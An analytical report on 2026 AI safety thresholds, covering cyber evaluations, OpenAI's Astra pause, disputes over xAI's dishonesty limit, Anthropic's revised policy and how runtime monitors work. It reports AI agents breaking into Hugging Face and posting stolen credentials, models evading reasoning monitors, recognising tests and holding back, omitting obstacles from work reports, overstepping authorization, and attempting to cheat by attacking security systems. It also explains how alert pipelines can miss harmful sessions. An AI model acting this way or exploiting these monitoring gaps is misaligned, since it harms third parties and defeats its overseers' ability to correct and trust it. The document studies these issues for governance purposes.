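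Anterola and colleagues collected the results of the simulation for successive models. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens per run.

| Model | Released | Average steps completed | Full attacks | Company's cyber threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | About 11 | 0 of 10 | Treated as High |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 | None defined |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 | Treated as High |
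| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10, later 6 of 10 | None |

Published comparisons differ because there are two figures for Mythos Preview. The AISI's April report gave three full attacks in ten runs. The figure of six comes from a later evaluation, apparently of a newer version of the model. Anterola and colleagues compare the later figure with GPT-5.5's result from April, so the gap looks wider than it did when the companies made their decisions.

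Three successes against two is no evidence of a difference, and even six against two is weak evidence. If two equally capable models had eight successes between them in 20 runs, the split would be at least that uneven about 17% of the time. On the hardest of the narrower tasks, GPT-5.5 had an average pass rate of 71.4%, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. It is safest to treat the two models as roughly equal, though Mythos Preview may be stronger at long attacks.

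The simulation was easier than a real attack on a well-run company. It had no active defenders, no security monitoring and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Neither model could complete a second simulation, of an attack on an industrial control system. The results therefore don't show whether either model could automate an operation against "reasonably hardened targets", which is one of the two ways to reach OpenAI's High level.

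OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High and released it on 23 April. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a full round of safety tests and feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before the release. Anthropic's policy no longer covered cyber operations, but the company still decided against a general release of Mythos Preview. It gave access only to selected organisations for defensive security work, through Project Glasswing.

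Anthropic, which had no cyber threshold, imposed a tighter restriction than OpenAI, which had one. Developers can evidently show restraint without a threshold, and crossing one need not lead to the most cautious response available. OpenAI's rule required adequate safeguards at High, and the company judged that it could provide them in a general release. But Anthropic could have lifted its restriction at any time without breaking its own policy, and outsiders had no written condition for judging such a decision.

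The same mismatch existed in February. Claude Opus 4.6 got further through the simulation than GPT-5.3-Codex, but only the OpenAI model was subject to a cyber threshold. Anthropic wrote in its policy at the time that the exact cyber threshold and safeguards were not yet clear.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

The threshold that OpenAI's Astra approached in August 2026 was the first in the table to interrupt a model's development. On 7 August, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI warned that it could not rule out the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, including isolated test environments, limited network access and better protection of the weights.

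OpenAI paused only part of its work on Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on 18 August that some of the model's training and testing met the new requirements, while a significant number of workloads remained paused. The company was moving safety and alignment work to the secure environments first.

Whether this amounts to the halt OpenAI promised in its framework depends on how one reads the text. It requires a halt until OpenAI has *specified* adequate safeguards, and the company published a list of controls on the day it announced the problem. A stricter reading would require development to stop until the safeguards are in place and tested. It is also unclear when the clause took effect, because OpenAI formally classified Astra as Critical only on 1 September, when it already considered the safeguards sufficient. A company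 that responds early to a possible threshold crossing can therefore finish its preparations before the promise to halt formally applies.

The delay caused by the threshold is difficult to measure. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. It attributed the wider slowdown to both this incident and the evidence about Astra. OpenAI restarted its largest held-back training run on 28 August and released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. The delay may have been shorter or longer than 27 days, because no planned release date was public, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted at the time that the original timing was unclear.

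OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. From 7 August, the company required this monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

### The evidence that Astra was Critical

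Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can build attacks on known software flaws. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. All were in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

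In tests led by experts, Astra also built a complete attack on a hardened browser. Opening a file in the browser was enough for the attack to escape the browser's sandbox and run commands on the computer. Astra also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

This is much stronger evidence than a quiz score, because the attacks worked on real software. OpenAI still had to judge whether the evidence met the wording of the threshold. The Critical level requires attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems", and OpenAI's published examples involve browser software and one operating system. OpenAI also wrote in its summary of the finding that Astra works "without a person guiding each step", which is a looser condition than the framework's "without human intervention". OpenAI did not use either point as a reason to wait for more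 evidence, though a company that wanted to avoid the Critical label could have.

### Were the safeguards enough?

OpenAI had to guard against criminals who use the model and against harmful actions by the model itself. In OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the refusals, eight attempts would give about an even chance of at least one success (1 − 0.915⁸ ≈ 0.51). OpenAI therefore also uses software that detects misuse across conversations and applies stricter rules to accounts it considers risky.

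To test Astra's own conduct, OpenAI gave it very hard hacking tasks and left a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. The result is encouraging, though less so if Astra could tell it was being tested. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes Astra as highly evaluation-aware, including in ways its written reasoning does not show.

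OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the general release with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced security work. OpenAI planned to extend this access to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The company expected the new checks to interrupt some legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

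A Critical classification led to a general release with some abilities restricted. Newman and colleagues had argued in 2025 that society would have to learn to refuse some releases as models approached such thresholds. None of the capability thresholds in the table has led a developer to abandon a release.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, held back without a published threshold

OpenAI did abandon the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but for a different reason. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying in late September 2026 that the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. The framework has no High or Critical level for such behaviour.

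OpenAI wrote in November that it holds back models like this one when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. It has also introduced safety cases, structured arguments that a model is safe enough for a particular use. The decision to hold this model back is good evidence that OpenAI will give up a release for safety reasons, but outsiders can learn little from it about triggers because they do not know what result would have been good enough.

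The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). In the passages that thezvi quotes, OpenAI says that both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. This seems close to the second reason for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra may well have been better than the abandoned model in this respect, but the published comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, so readers cannot tell how much changed.

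### Critical becomes routine

OpenAI did release the smaller GPT-6.1 models. About eight weeks after it first classified a model as Critical, it released GPT-6.1 Terra, which it also classified as Critical. Terra had the protections OpenAI had built for GPT-6 Astra. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), Terra cost $1 per million input tokens, half the price of its predecessor. OpenAI suggested using it to read invoices and enter the details into accounting software.

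In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which it built to find and exploit security flaws, only to selected customers approved for authorised security work, such as testing a company's defences. It later released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both rated Critical, to ordinary subscribers.

The classification no longer distinguishes these models. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that on OpenAI's test with the recent V8 and Chrome flaws, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 31.5% of attempts, GPT-6.2 Astra in 53.5% and GPT-6.2 Sol in 50.5%. Sol costs a quarter as much as Astra. An increase of that size, and its arrival in a much cheaper model, might justify new safeguards, but OpenAI's framework has no cyber threshold above Critical.

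OpenAI tightened the safeguards anyway. It made the GPT-6.2 models refuse more high-risk requests by default, partly because early tests had shown them to be less resistant to jailbreaks, and accepted that they would be less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests, and it showed more signs of evaluation awareness. A developer that carries safeguards over from one model to the next therefore has to retest them each time, because the protection can weaken even if the classification stays the same.

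GPT-6.2 Astra also reached the High threshold for self-improvement, which roughly means that it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a strong mid-career research engineer would. It is the first model at that level that OpenAI has released externally. Before expanding its internal use, OpenAI evaluated the model's behaviour, improved the isolation of the company's research systems and built Control Room, which monitors the work of OpenAI's models and can stop it. The phrase "first externally released model" leaves open whether an unreleased one had reached the threshold earlier.

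### Who made the decisions and who could check them

Three of the ten entries in the table are explicitly precautionary. A fourth, GPT-5.5, probably belongs with them, because OpenAI said it was "treating" such models as High, which leaves open whether they had met the threshold. Google reported that its model had passed an alert. The four Critical findings from September onward are statements that a model meets the threshold. The remaining entry, GPT-6.1 Astra, had no published threshold to meet.

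In every case, the developer classified its own model. For the newer reviews at each stage of development, OpenAI says only that its Safety Advisory Group and a board committee "may" review and oversee the decisions. The government did not control the decisions either. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about its plan to delay Astra.

Outsiders could sometimes check the evidence. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI lists cyber evaluations by the AISI, its US counterpart CAISI and the security company Irregular. These evaluators can confirm that a model has certain abilities, but they do not decide whether those abilities meet the High threshold.

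Newly discovered flaws are easier to verify, because the software's maker can reproduce them. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classified as high severity. Mozilla has begun to release fixes. OpenAI also reported working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and 588 of those flaws were previously unknown. The Critical threshold also depends on how much the researchers helped the model, which software maintainers cannot confirm by reproducing the flaws.

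External testers also disagree. OpenAI's biology tests showed little change from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, while Sequitur Research found large improvements and SecureBio found both gains and losses. In cybersecurity, the AISI placed GPT-6.2 Astra among the best available models, while Irregular's results showed no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. thezvi suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and held back. The tests may also measure different abilities. These disagreements cast little doubt on the Critical rating, which OpenAI had already given to GPT-6 Astra, but they would make a borderline case very hard to settle.

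The evidence for self-improvement is even harder to check. One of OpenAI's tests uses records of its own failed research experiments, and in another the model has to write faster code for an OpenAI chip. An outside group could not repeat either test without the company's help. Newman and colleagues want independent bodies to help set thresholds and test against them, because a company with money at stake should not be the only judge of what is safe enough. To do this for self-improvement, such a body would need access to the company's internal research.

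Eight of the ten entries come from OpenAI. Its models may have crossed more thresholds than its rivals' models, but it may also have set clearer thresholds, tested more thoroughly or published more. The table does not show which of these explains the difference, or how many crossings developers missed, because it includes only crossings that a developer noticed and announced.

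## Disputed cases: thresholds passed over, reinterpreted or rewritten

When a developer announces that its model has crossed a threshold, its trigger has worked at least in part. In the disputed cases, outsiders claim that a developer failed to hold back a model or test it again when its own rule required it to do so. Many of these claims come from the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks when AI companies change or break their safety policies. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* presents the group's complaints against xAI, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. She writes as an advocate, and her account of xAI differs from the company's documents on two important points.

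These cases cannot show how often developers break their rules, because the Midas Project looks for violations and nobody keeps a matching list of when companies complied. Companies that commit to something checkable are also easier to catch. xAI set a numerical limit and then published scores above it, so anyone could compare the two. Outsiders can check much less if a company's threshold is a phrase such as "meaningful help" or if the company never publishes its results.

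### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI (2025) published a first draft of its safety framework in February 2025. The draft covered only future models that were not yet in development, and xAI promised an update within three months. The update took six. In the framework of 20 August, xAI (2025) made it a condition of deployment that a model have "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK".

MASK is a set of 1,000 questions that tests whether a model lies under pressure. Testers put the model in a situation where it has an incentive to lie and record its answer. They then ask about its beliefs in a separate scenario and compare the two. A lie counts only if the model's beliefs are consistent, so

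dishonesty rate = share of questions with consistent beliefs × share of those on which the model lies.

A model can therefore pass without being honest. If its beliefs were consistent on only 45% of the questions and it lied on all of those, it would still be under xAI's limit.

Six days after the framework came out, xAI reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for a new programming model, Grok Code Fast 1. The table shows this and the other scores xAI reported up to April 2026.

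| Model | Date of report | Dishonesty rate | Under the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 43% | Yes |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 71.9% | No |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | September 2025 | 47% | Yes |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | September 2025 | 63% | No |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | November 2025 | 49% | Yes |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | November 2025 | 46% | Yes |
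| Grok 4.20, single agent | April 2026 | 27%, on a modified test | Yes |
| Grok 4.20, multiple agents | April 2026 | No result | Unknown |

xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) suggests that safety training may partly explain the high rate, because it taught the model to answer any request without a clear prohibited purpose. xAI did not expect many people to use the model as a general assistant, so it concluded that the score did "not currently pose serious concerns". Gallagher describes this as a claim that the threshold did not apply to a coding model. The card contains no such claim, and it doesn't mention the threshold at all.

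Critics replied that the intended use was irrelevant. A LessWrong post, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, points out that the framework's condition has no exception for a model's abilities or purpose. Gallagher adds that loss of control is arguably a greater risk with a model that acts on its own, as coding agents do. xAI also acknowledged in the card that people could use the model for general chat, and gave this as its reason for repeating most of the Grok 4 tests on it.

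xAI's best defence is a clause that it did not cite. At the end of the framework, it allows that the expected benefits of "a particular modality and/or type of release" might outweigh the risks found by one benchmark. A coding model could perhaps be such a type of release. But the framework's example is giving a model with dangerous cyber abilities to trusted parties for defence, and the card doesn't weigh any benefits against the MASK score. xAI clearly released a model that failed its stated condition. It is harder to prove that xAI broke the framework as a whole, because the exception is so loose that the limit was never firmly binding.

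Some people were using the model before xAI reported any score, because xAI had quietly released it under the codename "sonic" the week before the announcement. xAI then replaced it with several new versions in response to feedback, and the published MASK score is for the final version only.

Grok 4 Fast is a stronger case for the critics, although Gallagher does not mention it. It is a general-purpose model, so xAI could not point to a specialised use. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), the dishonesty rate without reasoning was 63%, and adding an instruction to be truthful reduced it only to 54%. The released model's standing instructions had no such sentence, although xAI had written in its framework that it tells its models not to deceive users. xAI rated the loss-of-control risk as low, again without mentioning the limit.

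xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports a dishonesty rate of 49%, which Gallagher gives as the honesty rate. The model therefore passed by one percentage point. With 1,000 questions, sampling error alone gives a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 52%. The framework has no rule for a result this close to the limit.

Two of the six scores from 2025 were over the limit, counting the two settings of a model separately. This failure rate applies to one rule at one company.

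xAI had a second numerical limit, which required its systems to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Grok 4.1's filter let through 3% of restricted biology questions, but 20% when testers added text designed to override the model's instructions. Whether Grok 4.1 met the limit could depend on whether such attacks count, and the framework doesn't specify this. The model might also refuse a question that gets past the filter, so the system's true answer rate could be lower than either figure.

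xAI did not act on the threshold it had set, but this does not show that Grok Code Fast 1 was dangerous. The Substack version of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment.

xAI (2025) kept both the MASK limit and the exception when it revised the framework in December to comply with SB 53. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) then reported a much lower score, but on a modified version of MASK, and it does not describe the changes. xAI gave no score for the mode in which several agents work together, because the test's instructions interfere with those that each agent receives. It released that mode anyway.

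On 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) replaced the framework with one that has no numerical limits. xAI now promises to go ahead only if the risks are acceptable, a decision that reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". It still runs honesty tests. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* lists a version of the MASK test called "MASK-Rectified", and xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) includes a correction to its MASK results, made five days after the card's original date. Under the old rule, such a correction could have put a model over the limit after its release.

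### Did GPT-5.3-Codex need safeguards against misalignment?

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI released in February 2026, is about what a rule means. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it was treating the model as High in cybersecurity and "activating the associated safeguards", although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold.

At this level, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misuse and, before the company's own staff use the model on a large scale, safeguards against misalignment. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company guarded against misuse by training the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing passwords. It also used automated classifiers to detect suspicious activity and send high-risk traffic to a less capable model, GPT-5.2.

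The Midas Project accused OpenAI of leaving out the safeguards against misalignment, which Fortune (2026) says are supposed to prevent a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its true abilities. The group also argued that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53. The law requires large developers to follow their published frameworks and, as Fortune notes, prohibits misleading statements about compliance.

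OpenAI rejected this reading but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the additional safeguards were needed only when a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work on its own for long periods. It had tried to make this clear in the system card, where, according to Gallagher, it also acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, both concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

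OpenAI's interpretation adds a second condition, long-range autonomy. Gallagher reports that OpenAI has no robust way to evaluate it. A company that waited for a test to show this ability might wait indefinitely, however good its models became at hacking.

The interpretation also fits badly with OpenAI's use of precaution. OpenAI classified the model as High because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the cyber threshold. Under the same standard for autonomy, the lack of a reliable test would have been a reason to apply the safeguards. OpenAI could reply that the framework requires precaution only for the ability it names as a threshold, but OpenAI would still be deciding for itself which of the two conditions to treat with precaution.

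The substance of OpenAI's position has a reasonable argument behind it, since a model that can find software flaws but loses track of a task after an hour seems less able to deceive its developer over a long period. But this would have been a good reason to write the rule differently before the model existed. OpenAI had time to do so, because it had already written in the system card for an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, that it expected models to cross the High cyber threshold in the near future.

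OpenAI's next system card covered the subject more openly, with a section on misalignment risks and internal deployment. It was for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber ability. The new section doesn't settle what the framework required in February. The duty depends on large-scale internal use, and only OpenAI knows how widely its staff were using GPT-5.3-Codex. The published framework is still version 2, so the disputed wording still applies to later models.

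### When an update needs new tests

Google's case concerns when earlier test results no longer cover an updated model. On 12 February 2026, Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini models reason for longer. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework, which Gallagher quotes, calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

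The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. By Gallagher's account, a spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied. When the group asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had done further safety evaluations, which supported the decision to launch. On 19 February, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card. Gallagher infers from this that Deep Think had been running on the new model, and that users had been using an unannounced frontier model for seven days.

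This sequence of events makes her suspicion plausible but doesn't prove it. Companies often have several models close to release, and the same improvement could have gone into two products at different times. Somebody would have to see which model Google was running that week to settle the matter.

The quoted condition is about performance, however, so the underlying model matters less than both sides suggest. Longer reasoning can improve a model's answers without changing its weights, so an evaluation that gives the model less time to think may underestimate what users can get out of it. Even if Deep Think did run on Gemini 3 Pro, a score 2.7 times as high would be a good reason to test again. Better results on abstract puzzles don't necessarily mean greater help with weapons or cyberattacks, but a retest would check whether they do in this case.

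Google may well have complied. If the additional evaluations covered the dangers in its framework, Google did the required testing but didn't publish it, whereas if they were a routine check for offensive or harmful answers, Google missed the trigger. The spokesperson's description fits either. Retesting matters particularly at Google because its framework sets no regular schedule, so tests between major releases happen only if someone decides that a change is big enough.

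### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic changed its commitments. It had supported SB 53 and already had a safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it set detailed thresholds and promised to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Shortly before the law took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the legal requirement.

Gallagher describes the new document as much thinner, saying it defines levels of risk but does not attach binding safeguards to them. Anthropic therefore had a detailed voluntary policy and a legally binding one that gave it wide discretion. Breaking a promise in the voluntary policy would not by itself have violated the legal requirement to follow the compliance framework.

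A company has an understandable reason to keep its legal document separate from its voluntary policy. Once a breach can lead to a fine, every ambitious commitment becomes a legal risk, and lawyers will want to remove any that the company isn't certain it can honour. With two documents, the company can keep those commitments in the voluntary policy. The drawback is that the law then enforces only what the company was already sure it could do. OpenAI made a similar division in May 2026.

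In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its voluntary policy with version 3.0 and dropped the central promise to pause. The company no longer has to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. The policy now relies largely on published plans for safety work and on risk reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its models and explains how it is addressing them.

Anthropic still uses thresholds. Its April 2026 policy has one for faster AI research, and in September the company judged Claude Opus 5.5 against two levels for chemical and biological weapons. The main change is in what Anthropic promises to do if a model crosses a threshold before the safeguards are ready. Anthropic published the change and explained its reasons, so nobody can accuse it of secretly ignoring a rule. But anyone who had relied on the old promise, including legislators who saw company frameworks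 as a basis for regulation, could not hold Anthropic to it.

### Pressure on the people who judge the tests

Gallagher quotes Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, as since saying that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If Anthropic had found that a model had crossed certain thresholds, it could have been forced to slow down while its competitors carried on, which would have been commercially devastating. Karnofsky does not believe that this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. He is well placed to know, but he has an interest in the answer, and outsiders have little evidence either way.

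A simple calculation shows where the pressure comes from. Suppose a company thinks there is a probability p that its model has crossed a threshold. Declaring a crossing costs the company C. Failing to declare a real one would eventually cost it L, through accidents, lawsuits and lost trust. If it considers only its own losses, it declares a crossing when p × L is greater than C, or

p > C / L.

Suppose L is $10 billion. If declaring a crossing requires $100 million of additional safeguards, the company should declare one as soon as it thinks the chance of a crossing is more than 1%. If declaring requires a halt that costs $4 billion, it will want to be more than 40% sure. These figures are invented, but the pattern fits the record of releases, in which developers readily took precautions when they had safeguards to apply and could still release the model. A stronger promise to halt can lead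 a company to demand more evidence before it admits that the promise applies.

The best argument for risk reports over fixed thresholds is that staff have less reason to deny a dangerous ability if admitting it does not automatically stop the company's work. They can also describe a risk as uncertain or growing instead of forcing it into a yes or no, so their account of the danger may be more honest. However, a report protects people only if someone acts on it, and Anthropic still decides whether to do so. Staff also still face pressure to play down risks, though probably less, because an alarming report would embarrass the company or attract regulators.

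Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company could not make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead". The argument is that if Anthropic stopped and others did not, dangerous models would appear anyway, and a company that cares about safety would have less influence over them. This is plausible when several companies are closely matched. But every company can make the same argument about the others, and if they all accept it, nobody stops. The argument therefore supports a rule that binds all of them better than it supports having no rule.

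Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted this outcome in July 2024. As Gallagher summarises their argument, investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate safety promises that reduced their returns, so even a company founded for safety would have to behave like its rivals. Anthropic's revision fits the prediction. However, a company could also weaken a promise because it had learned the promise was badly designed, and Karnofsky's account contains elements of both explanations.

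### Were conditional commitments a mistake?

Some critics in the AI safety community argue that people worried about AI could have told governments in 2023 that progress was already too fast and asked for measures to slow it down, but that most instead asked companies and governments to promise action later if tests showed danger. These critics think a large share of the field's talent then went into designing tests that still don't give clear answers, and into policies that companies abandoned as soon as they became burdensome.

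They would have preferred measures that take effect immediately, such as legal liability for harm caused by AI, limits on new data centres or taxes on AI chips. They also think campaigners should have spent more time explaining the danger directly to politicians. A conditional promise let a politician agree with everyone and postpone the hard decision.

Defenders of conditional commitments concede that some of the original hopes now look unrealistic, because the political will to slow AI down has been weaker than they expected. But they think this lack of will counts even more heavily against campaigns for an immediate pause, which have achieved almost nothing. They also argue that a worldwide pause in 2023 would have come too early, because the models of the time posed little catastrophic danger and researchers would have lost the chance to study more capable ones. The largest companies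 now routinely test for dangerous abilities and add safeguards, and both SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice build on that practice.

The evidence from later in 2026 doesn't fully support either side. OpenAI partially paused work on Astra, so the claim that thresholds never lead to action is too strong. But the pause lasted only weeks, and OpenAI released the model. The critics compare thresholds with liability or limits on data centres, which have largely not been tried, so nobody can observe how much the same effort would have achieved if it had gone into campaigning for them.

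The two strategies also have more in common than the debate suggests. Liability applies only after harm has occurred, so it is a trigger with a very late indicator. The EU's duties for models with systemic risk, which one of these critics counts as direct regulation, start from a compute threshold. The main disagreement is over whether a duty should apply only after a company's own test finds a dangerous ability. The critics have a good argument here from the record so far, since the company chooses the test and bears the consequences of the result.

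Another proposal addresses thresholds that change as models improve. Companies would ask what commitments people would have written several years ago and act as if they had made them. Under a rule people might have written in 2020, for example, signs of deceptive behaviour would already have called for a pause. Companies would also treat an ambiguous result as a reason to stop, because the possibility of danger is enough. The proposal would keep people from gradually getting used to abilities that once alarmed them. But an imagined commitment is even easier to dispute than a written one, and some old thresholds were mistaken.

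### What drafting can fix and what needs an outside authority

OpenAI could have prevented most of its dispute by adding one sentence to the framework, specifying whether a model needs the misalignment safeguards whenever it has High cyber ability or only when it is also autonomous. If it chose the second rule, OpenAI would also have needed to name a test for autonomy and specify what happens while no reliable test exists. Critics might have disliked the rule, but they could have objected before a release depended on it.

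Google's retesting rule could likewise define a material increase, such as a set gain on named tests. It could also require the company to test each model with the longest reasoning time users can buy, and to publish the date and scope of every evaluation. Outsiders would then know whether new tests were due, but only someone with access to Google's records could confirm which model was running and what the evaluations covered.

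Better drafting of xAI's framework would have helped only with the close cases. The framework could have specified the version of MASK, applied the limit to every available mode, and required the upper end of the 95% interval to be below 50%. Grok 4.1 with reasoning would then have failed, and xAI would have had to make the multi-agent mode of Grok 4.20 testable or withhold it. But a score of 71.9% is over the limit on any interpretation. xAI published that score, critics noticed it within weeks, and the model stayed on the market. Stopping that release would have required an authority able to delay it, or at least to demand a public explanation.

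Anthropic's revision is the hardest of these cases to prevent by wording the rule more carefully, because a company can rewrite its own rule. Publishing each change with the reasons for it would help outsiders tell whether it improves the rule or weakens it. The company could also promise to apply a weaker threshold only to models whose training starts after the change, but it could withdraw that promise too. Only a minimum standard that the company does not control would limit how far it could weaken its thresholds.

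Independent audits would not provide such a standard. Gallagher argues that an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance with its Frontier Compliance Framework, because the company designed that document to be easy to pass. She points to financial accounting, where a separate body with technical expertise writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees that body. The policy analyst Dean Ball has defended SB 53 for leaving the content to companies, arguing that the technology changes too fast for officials to know the best standards.

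Ball's objection is strongest against an authority that would set the capability thresholds itself. It is weaker against one that would only interpret a company's rules before a release, decide whether an update needs new tests, and enforce the company's published limits, because that role doesn't require knowing the right score on any test. Such an authority could have dealt with the disputes over xAI, OpenAI and Google, but it could not have stopped Anthropic from weakening its own promise.

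## Runtime alerts and incident reports as triggers

Runtime alerts and incident reports are triggers that act while a model is already running, whereas the disputes over xAI, OpenAI and Google concerned decisions around a release. Both triggers depend on what a model has done, so nobody has to infer its behavior from a test score. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) when the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's staff had received several alerts beforehand and had not stopped the agents. California decided that its reporting rule did not cover the attack.

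### From a signal to a shutdown

OpenAI described its current monitor in August 2026, after the attack. The monitor works in stages:

1. Small detectors called activation classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces.
2. If a classifier picks up a possible problem, automated investigators, which need more computing power, examine the model's actions, any reasoning they can read and the whole sequence of events. They look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.
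3. The system sends an alert. OpenAI aims to do this within 30 minutes after the monitor surfaces the activity.
4. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour.
5. Those teams have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

When a test score is ambiguous, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can ask for more evidence, but an ambiguous alert of the highest priority should lead to a pause. People still have to carry out the pause. In August, OpenAI was working on software that would end an evaluation automatically if nobody responded to the alert.

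The first 30 minutes start when the monitor surfaces the activity, so the target doesn't cover any earlier delay. Even if everything works, up to an hour can pass between detection and a pause. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), agents first obtained confidential data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on 11 July. By 05:04, working credentials for the company's systems were on a message board that other agents could read. A pause after an hour would have come too late to prevent this, but most of the damage came later, as the attack continued for two more days.

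### One real alert in a hundred

Harmful behaviour is rare, so even a very accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a developer monitors 10 million sessions a month and 100 of them are harmful. The monitor flags 99% of the harmful sessions and 0.1% of the harmless ones:

100 × 0.99 = 99 real alerts

9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000 false alerts

99 / (99 + 10,000) ≈ 1%.

About one alert in a hundred is real. Raising the sensitivity to 100% would add one real alert. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to about 1 in 100,000.

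If each alert takes one person half an hour, the alerts would take about 5,050 hours a month. That would require 32 full-time staff, who would spend nearly all their time on false alarms. A new alert would arrive about every four minutes, day and night. Reviewers who have dismissed a hundred alerts in a row may dismiss the next one too quickly.

The developer can raise the alert level so that the monitor flags only the more obvious cases, or add a second check. The first row of the table is the example above, and the other rows use invented error rates.

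| Setting | Harmful sessions caught | Missed | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real | Staff hours a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low alert level | 99 | 1 | 10,000 | 1% | 5,050 |
| Higher alert level | 80 | 20 | 1,000 | 7% | 540 |
| Very high alert level | 50 | 50 | 100 | 33% | 75 |
| Low alert level plus automated investigator | 94 | 6 | 100 | 48% | 97 |

In the last row, the investigator clears 99% of the false alerts and wrongly clears 5% of the real ones. This is much better than raising the alert level, and it is the reason for a design like OpenAI's. But it assumes that the investigator doesn't make the same mistakes as the classifier. Legitimate security research looks like an attack and could fool both. If the investigator cleared only 90% of the false alerts, the share of real alerts among those remaining would drop to about 9%.

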